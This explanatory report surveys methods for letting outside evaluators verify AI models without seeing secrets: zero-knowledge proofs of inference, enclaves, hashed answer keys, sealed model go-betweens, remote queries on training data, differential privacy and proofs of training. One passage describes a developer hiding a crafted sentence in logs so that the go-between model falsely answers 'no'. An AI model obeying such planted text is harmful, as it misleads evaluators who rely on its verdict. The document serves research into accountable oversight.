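Language models were too large for practical proofs until recently. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve took an average of 104 seconds to produce a proof for the smallest GPT-2 model and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, for only 16 tokens of text, using 32 processor threads. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference of Llama-2-7B.

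In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which work on each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports these results:

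- One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on a processor with 24 threads.
- The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common serving program.

The speed depends on proving 24 requests together. Proving one request at a time runs at 17 tokens per second, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, so a full 1,024-token request takes about a minute. That is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, by Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

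*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a similar speed for a different kind of proof. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one workstation GPU, for about 6.4 cents. The proof also covers how the model picked each token and where the reply ended, so a provider can't secretly cut an answer short. But the proof isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable mainly suits models whose weights are public.

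### What a valid proof leaves open

These systems prove the computations of a slightly different model from the one customers use. Ordinary serving software calculates with floating-point numbers, and its rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests. FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that everyone gets the same result. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version picks a different next token than the 16-bit model does at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. If the lower rate held for a 100-token reply and each position were independent, the two versions would write the same reply less than once in 1,000 attempts.

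Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test in which none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A looser check can accept such replies, but it doesn't establish how the provider generated them. For now, a developer that wants to give exact proofs has to serve the whole-number version. Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove ordinary floating-point replies without changing how a provider serves them. That would remove the need for a whole-number version, but Song is a single independent researcher and others still need to check the claim.

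FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and doesn't hide the architecture. The time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast code all match. An evaluator also needs to get the commitment from someone she trusts, because if the developer gives her a commitment to the wrong model, every proof for that model will still be valid.

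### The cost beside an enclave

The table compares these results with Pour Demain's enclave test of GLM-5.1.

| Method | Model and hardware | Measured cost | Hides the questions from the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | GLM-5.1, 744 billion parameters; eight H200s | 6.7% slower | Yes, unless someone breaks the enclave |
| Multi-party computation (PUMA) | LLaMA-7B; separate servers | About 5 minutes for one token, with constant traffic between servers | Yes |
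| Homomorphic encryption (Themis) | Llama-3-8B; one H100 | 366 seconds for a 128-token input | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters; one H100 | 72 to 94 times the GPU time; 18.78 MB per request | No |
| Proof that isn't zero-knowledge (Sable) | Qwen2.5-32B; one RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 50 times the computing time; about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | No |

The baselines differ, so large differences between the rows matter much more than small ones. Proofs for a few thousand answers from a very large model are already practical, but they don't keep the evaluator's questions secret. The methods that keep them secret work only on models much smaller than the ones she most wants to test.

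### Hashed answers and a model as go-between

An evaluator may only need to hide the correct answers. A test on biological weapons, for example, could ask which change makes a pathogen more dangerous. Publishing the question may be acceptable, but publishing the answer key would tell readers how to make the change. Hashmarks, which Paul Bricman proposed in 2023, replaces each answer in the key with its hash. Anyone can then run the test on any model, hash the model's answer and check whether it matches the hash in the key. Experts write the key once, and the developer doesn't have to give outsiders access.

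The main weakness is that answers can be guessed. If the answer is one of four options, four attempts reveal it. Even with a million plausible answers and a hash deliberately slowed to one second per guess, one computer can try them all in under 12 days, and 1,000 computers can do it in about 17 minutes. A capable model makes guessing easier because it can list the most likely answers first. The method therefore works best for long or unusual answers, but those are the hardest to match exactly. A model that writes "half a milligram" is marked wrong if the key is "0.5 mg". The questions are also public, so developers can train on them.

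Another approach is to run an AI model on both sides' secrets in a sealed environment and release only its answer. Shumailov and colleagues described this in 2025 as Trusted Capable Model Environments. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a developer's test logs show its model helping with a particular attack. She can't describe the attack to the developer, and the developer won't release the logs. They choose another model whose weights are public, agree on its exact instructions and let only a yes or no leave the machine. A language model can answer such a question even though nobody could write it as a formula for multi-party computation.

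The main weakness is that the go-between can make mistakes or be fooled. A dishonest developer could hide a sentence in the logs that makes the model answer "no", after testing different sentences on its own copy of the public model until one worked. Using a model that neither side has seen would prevent this testing, but both sides would have to trust its supplier. The sealed environment also needs protection. If it is an enclave, both sides must again trust a chip. They could instead use an offline computer that both have inspected and both guard, and destroy its storage afterward.

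### Enclaves with spot checks

An evaluator could combine an enclave's speed with the stronger evidence of a proof. For example, an enclave could run 10,000 secret questions and sign all the answers. The evaluator would then pick 300 answers at random and ask for proofs of them. She has to choose the 300 after all the answers are final, because otherwise a cheat could answer only those questions honestly. If 1 percent of the answers were false, she would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. At FlashProve's rates, the 300 proofs would take two to three times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the text of all 10,000.

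The prover needs the questions in readable form, so it should also run inside the enclave. If the developer produces the proofs elsewhere, the developer will see those 300 questions, and they can't safely be used again. The enclave also has to run the whole-number version of the model for the entire test, or genuine answers will fail the check. The proofs protect only the correctness of the results, so anyone who breaks the enclave can still get the questions and the weights.

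Proofs could also fill a gap in the Gemini pilot, whose paper describes no check that the public service used the tested weights. If the enclave calculated a commitment to the weights it loaded, the public service could later use that commitment to prove that some of its replies came from the same weights. Anthropic lists this among FlashProve's uses. The evaluator wouldn't have to reveal any secret questions, because ordinary prompts are enough for this check.

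## Examining training data without receiving a copy

If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, tests of the finished model can't always show whether it was trained on many papers about the pathogen or none, but a search of its training data might. Outsiders also want to know whether the data contain private information, copyrighted books or benchmark questions. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, add that auditors who know what a model was trained on can choose better tests, for example by testing hacking ability more thoroughly if the data include a lot of text on cyberattacks.

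Developers rarely share their training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains language models, lists three typical worries: the privacy of users and of people who appear in the data, the security of the system, and the loss of valuable intellectual property. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) adds copyright liability. Better technology helps less with this worry, because it can stop a researcher from copying the books in a training set, but the developer may be just as afraid of an accurate count of them.

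### Sending the question to the data

With a remote query, the data stay where they are and the researcher's code goes to them. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many documents discuss a certain pathogen. In the procedure that EleutherAI describes, she would do roughly the following:

1. She downloads a mock dataset from the developer. It has the same fields as the real one, such as text and source, but its contents are invented.
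2. She writes a program that counts the relevant documents and tests it on the mock data.
3. She submits the program to the developer.
4. The developer's staff read it and approve it, ask for changes or refuse. They would probably refuse a program that returned whole documents.
5. The approved program runs on the real data, on the developer's machines.
6. The developer checks the answer, say 312 documents, and releases it.

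PySyft, the software behind the double-blind tests, can manage these steps. This simpler version doesn't hide the evaluator's code, so searching for secret benchmark questions would reveal them to the developer. The evaluator could instead submit hashes of every 12-word sequence in her questions, and the developer's machine could compare them with hashes of the sequences in its data. The developer would then recognise only sequences it already had. The search would miss reworded questions.

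### The search for three harmless microbes

EleutherAI and OpenMined tried a remote query on a non-public training set of more than 200,000 documents. The set combined parts of two public collections with a private dataset from the UK's AI Safety Institute that contained many documents about biological agents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the set covered three stand-ins for more dangerous agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza viruses and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

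She used TF-IDF, a keyword method that gives a document a higher score if it uses the search term often and few other documents use it. In one common version, a word found in 20 of 200,000 documents gets a weight of ln(200,000/20), or 9.2, while a word found in 20,000 gets 2.3.

| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision (share of returned documents that were relevant) | Recall (share of relevant documents that it returned) |
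|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The search worked best for subtilis, probably because people write that name in fewer ways. Many of the documents it missed were about products and reagents. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 flagged documents and gave the evaluator only a summary.

The partners wanted a yes-or-no answer for each agent, and these results are good enough for that if the data contain several relevant documents. If there are five and a search has a 57 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it will miss all five only 1.5 percent of the time. But if there is only one, the search will miss it 43 percent of the time, and EleutherAI warns that large models can learn from just a few loosely related documents.

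The partners could calculate recall because they already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator of a real training set doesn't know this and can't browse the data to see what her search missed. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to first measure how well a search works on their own data. The project also did not resolve how an evaluator can be sure that her program ran as written, on the data the developer promised.

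### Who may refuse a question

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an earlier pilot that used the same procedure at DailyMotion. The pilot was part of the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content that began after the 2019 shootings in New Zealand. The dataset listed each video's title and tags and how strongly DailyMotion's algorithm recommended it. Outside researchers examined whether the algorithm disproportionately favoured highly suggestive videos and found that it didn't. Because the researchers never saw the data, the pilot avoided an extensive legal review.

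Beers and Toner also describe the 2024 enclave trial with GPT-2, and conclude from both cases that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses. Their conclusion seems right for questions with short answers, such as a count or a correlation, but is less convincing when an evaluator needs to read documents to find out what to ask.

In every deployment Beers and Toner knew of, the owner could refuse any question, and the public might never learn that anyone had asked. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research, and cite a proposed American law under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and social media companies would have to provide the data.

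### What hospitals and statistics offices already do

Researchers have for years worked under similar rules with tax, census and health records. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency, follows principles known as the Five Safes. Its research service had 868 active projects in July 2026, according to ONS figures, and 254 of them had started in the previous 12 months. The table shows how well each principle would suit a developer's training data.

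| Principle | At the statistics office | With training data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Only trained, accredited researchers get access | Works much the same way |
| Safe projects | Research must be ethical and benefit the public | The developer has a stake in the answer, so someone else should approve projects |
| Safe settings | Researchers use the office's secure systems | Works much the same way |
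| Safe outputs | Staff check that results don't identify anyone | Staff also have to look for trade secrets |
| Safe data | Researchers see only records without identities | Names occur throughout web text, and removing them would change what the researcher is examining |

ONS officers check that everything a researcher wants to take out protects confidentiality and fits the project's aims, as ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* explains.

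OpenSAFELY, a British service for research on medical records, comes closer to a remote query. It covers around 58 million people, according to NIHR ARC Oxford and Thames Valley. Researchers write their programs using randomly generated dummy data and never work directly with real records (Bennett Institute, 2025). OpenSAFELY sends each finished program to the patient data, and the researcher sees only tables and graphs.

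Two trained checkers review OpenSAFELY's results before release. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) says that checkers must pass an exam and don't have direct access to the raw data either. OpenSAFELY also logs every query and publishes the code, so outsiders can see what researchers asked. A developer could do the same, and refusals would be easier to notice if the log included them.

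MedPerf, a platform from MLCommons for testing medical AI, sends a model instead of a statistical program. Each hospital runs the model on its own patients' data, which never leave the hospital, and reports how well the model performed. The hospital then holds a readable copy of the model unless the test runs in an enclave.

An evaluator could send a model to run on a developer's training data in the same way. A classifier that recognises weapons instructions might catch a recipe that a keyword search would miss because the text never includes the pathogen's name.

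### Ten trillion tokens

A modern training set is small enough to search in full. Ten trillion tokens at 4 bytes each take up 40 TB, which a hundred machines that each read 1 GB per second can search for a word in about seven minutes. Running a classifier with 100 million parameters over the same text takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ calculations. A GPU that performs 400 trillion calculations per second would need about 1,400 hours to do this, and a hundred of them would need about 14 hours.

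However, people can't check all the results by hand. At 1,000 tokens per document, the collection has 10 billion documents. A search that performed like the RSV search would return 3 million of them, and about 2.7 million of those would be irrelevant. A reviewer could read a random sample of 400 results and estimate the share of relevant documents to within about 3 percentage points. The evaluator would want to read that sample herself, but the developer might allow this only under supervision at its own site.

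Releasing only totals protects the people in the training data, but the totals can still reveal what mix of data the developer used. A rival may want to know, for example, what share is computer code or scientific papers. A statistics office doesn't face this risk because it has no reason to hide its averages.

### How two harmless answers reveal a record

In *Checking research outputs for confidentiality risks*, Ritchie and Springbett give the example of a table of earnings in a small village, which could reveal what the highest earner makes. A simple defence is to refuse to release any count below ten.

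That rule doesn't stop someone from subtracting one answer from another. Suppose a developer trains on customers' chats, with one record per customer. A researcher asks how many customers mention depression, and the answer is 4,213. Then she asks for the same count, leaving out the only vet in a certain village, and the answer is 4,212. Both counts are far above ten, but together they reveal that the vet mentioned depression.

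Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn this way by adding random noise to every answer. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, let M be the procedure that answers the query, and let S be any set of possible answers. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for all such D, D′ and S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. One record can change a count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, and the noise x has the density

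p(x) = ¼ e^(−|x|/2)

If the true count changes by 1, this density changes by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Any answer the researcher sees is therefore at most 1.65 times as likely with the vet's record as without it, and vice versa. The noise shifts the count by less than 2 in 63 percent of cases and by less than 6 in 95 percent. She might get 4,211 for the first question and 4,214 for the second, and would learn very little about the vet from the difference.

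Each further answer reveals a little more. Ten queries at ε = 0.5 add up to a total ε of 5. The last column of the table shows the most certain a researcher could become if she started out thinking the vet was equally likely to have mentioned depression or not.

| Queries at ε = 0.5 | Total ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
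| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

After ten queries the guarantee offers almost no protection, so the data owner has to set a total budget and stop answering when researchers have used it up. If the budget is 1 and she wants to answer ten queries, each answer gets ε = 0.1 and noise with a scale of 10. Her counts will then usually be within 30 of the truth, which is a small error for a count of 4,213.

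Noise matters a great deal when counting hazardous documents, because an evaluator may need to tell zero from three. Even with a noise scale of 2, if she guesses "three" whenever the noisy answer is above 1.5 and "zero" otherwise, she will be wrong about 24 percent of the time. But a paper about a pathogen usually isn't anyone's private record, so the developer can often give an exact count and add noise only when answering questions about people.

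Web text is also difficult because one person can appear in many documents. Protecting someone who appears in up to 50 documents requires noise with a scale of 100 at ε = 0.5, since that person's documents can change the count by 50, and nobody knows in advance how many documents mention a given person.

### Was this the data that trained the model?

A developer could answer every query accurately but use a different dataset from the one it trained on, such as a copy with pirated books removed. Publishing a hash of the whole dataset before training would make later edits detectable, but it wouldn't show that the developer trained the model on that dataset, or only on that dataset.

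*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains why the obvious check, repeating the training and comparing the weights, is unworkable. Repeating the training would cost as much as the original run, the developer probably wouldn't reveal the data and weights, and a dishonest developer might construct a fake record that leads to the same weights.

Choi and colleagues proposed a cheaper test. The developer hashes every document and uses the hashes to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document would change both, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the saved checkpoints. The auditor then uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. She measures

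memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

where a lower loss means a better prediction. If the average loss is 3.2 and a document's loss falls from 3.3 to 2.9 between two checkpoints, its memorisation rises from −0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that the model trained on it in between. Choi and colleagues estimated that testing 1 percent of the data this way would cost 1.3 percent as much as the original training.

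This catches a developer that claims to have used data it didn't. A developer with something to hide is more likely to train on documents it doesn't declare, and the auditor can't measure memorisation of a text she doesn't have. She can expose such additions by retraining part of the run, if she picks the right part. Choi and colleagues concede that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data aren't known in advance.

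Newer systems keep a log during training and check randomly chosen steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that keeps a signed log with fingerprints of the data and weights at every step, and replays about 1 percent of the steps. It detected nearly all additions of undeclared text large enough to matter, but the tests spread that text evenly over the run. If a developer put all of it into 100 steps, a 1 percent check would have about a 37 percent chance of missing all of them.

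Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give similar odds in *ReplayAudit* for fine-tuning by an outside provider. Checking 10 of 200 steps catches a single bad step 5 percent of the time and at least one of ten bad steps 41 percent of the time. They tried to improve these odds by checking steps with unusual statistics first. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this method flagged 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 steps that the provider had skipped.

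Zero-knowledge proofs could check every training step without showing anyone the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small add-on to the model. At that rate, proving a 1,000-step run would take 34 to 69 hours. The table compares the methods.

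| Method | Largest language model tested | Extra cost | What the checker has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | Data, weights and code |
| Signed log with replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Training takes up to 19% longer | The log, the starting state and the final weights |
| Random replay (ReplayAudit) | 7 billion, fine-tuning only | Depends on how many steps the auditor replays | Saved training states and data for the chosen steps |
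| Zero-knowledge proof (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion, fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the training step | The proof |

Only the last method keeps both the data and the weights from the checker, and it is far too slow for training a leading model from scratch. Liu and Sharma designed their method for developers who publish at least the final weights. Their method also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, which they assume the developer can't forge or alter. That assumption may be reasonable for academic research, but a large company would have the skill and perhaps the motive to try.

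*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can prove how well its model predicts given texts, without proving how the model was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor picks the texts, and the developer then proves the model's prediction error on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An author could use this to test a passage from her book, since an unusually low error suggests that the model memorised it. The result wouldn't establish whether the model trained on the book, because a model can train on a book without memorising that passage, or learn the passage from quotations elsewhere.

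Even a complete proof of training would not establish where the data came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), like earlier work on such proofs, assumes that someone has authenticated the dataset. Without that, a developer could have another model rewrite pirated books, train on the new versions and truthfully prove that it had done so. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs also don't hide the training process, which is often a trade secret.

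An enclave is probably the most practical option for a large model. It could hash the data as they arrive, train the model and sign a statement linking the data's hash to the finished weights. Remote queries could then be restricted to data with the same hash. The slowdown was modest in tests on eight GPUs, but nobody has reported using enclaves this way for a leading model, which trains on thousands. The enclave would also have to cover every stage of training, because a developer could otherwise start from weights already trained on the books.
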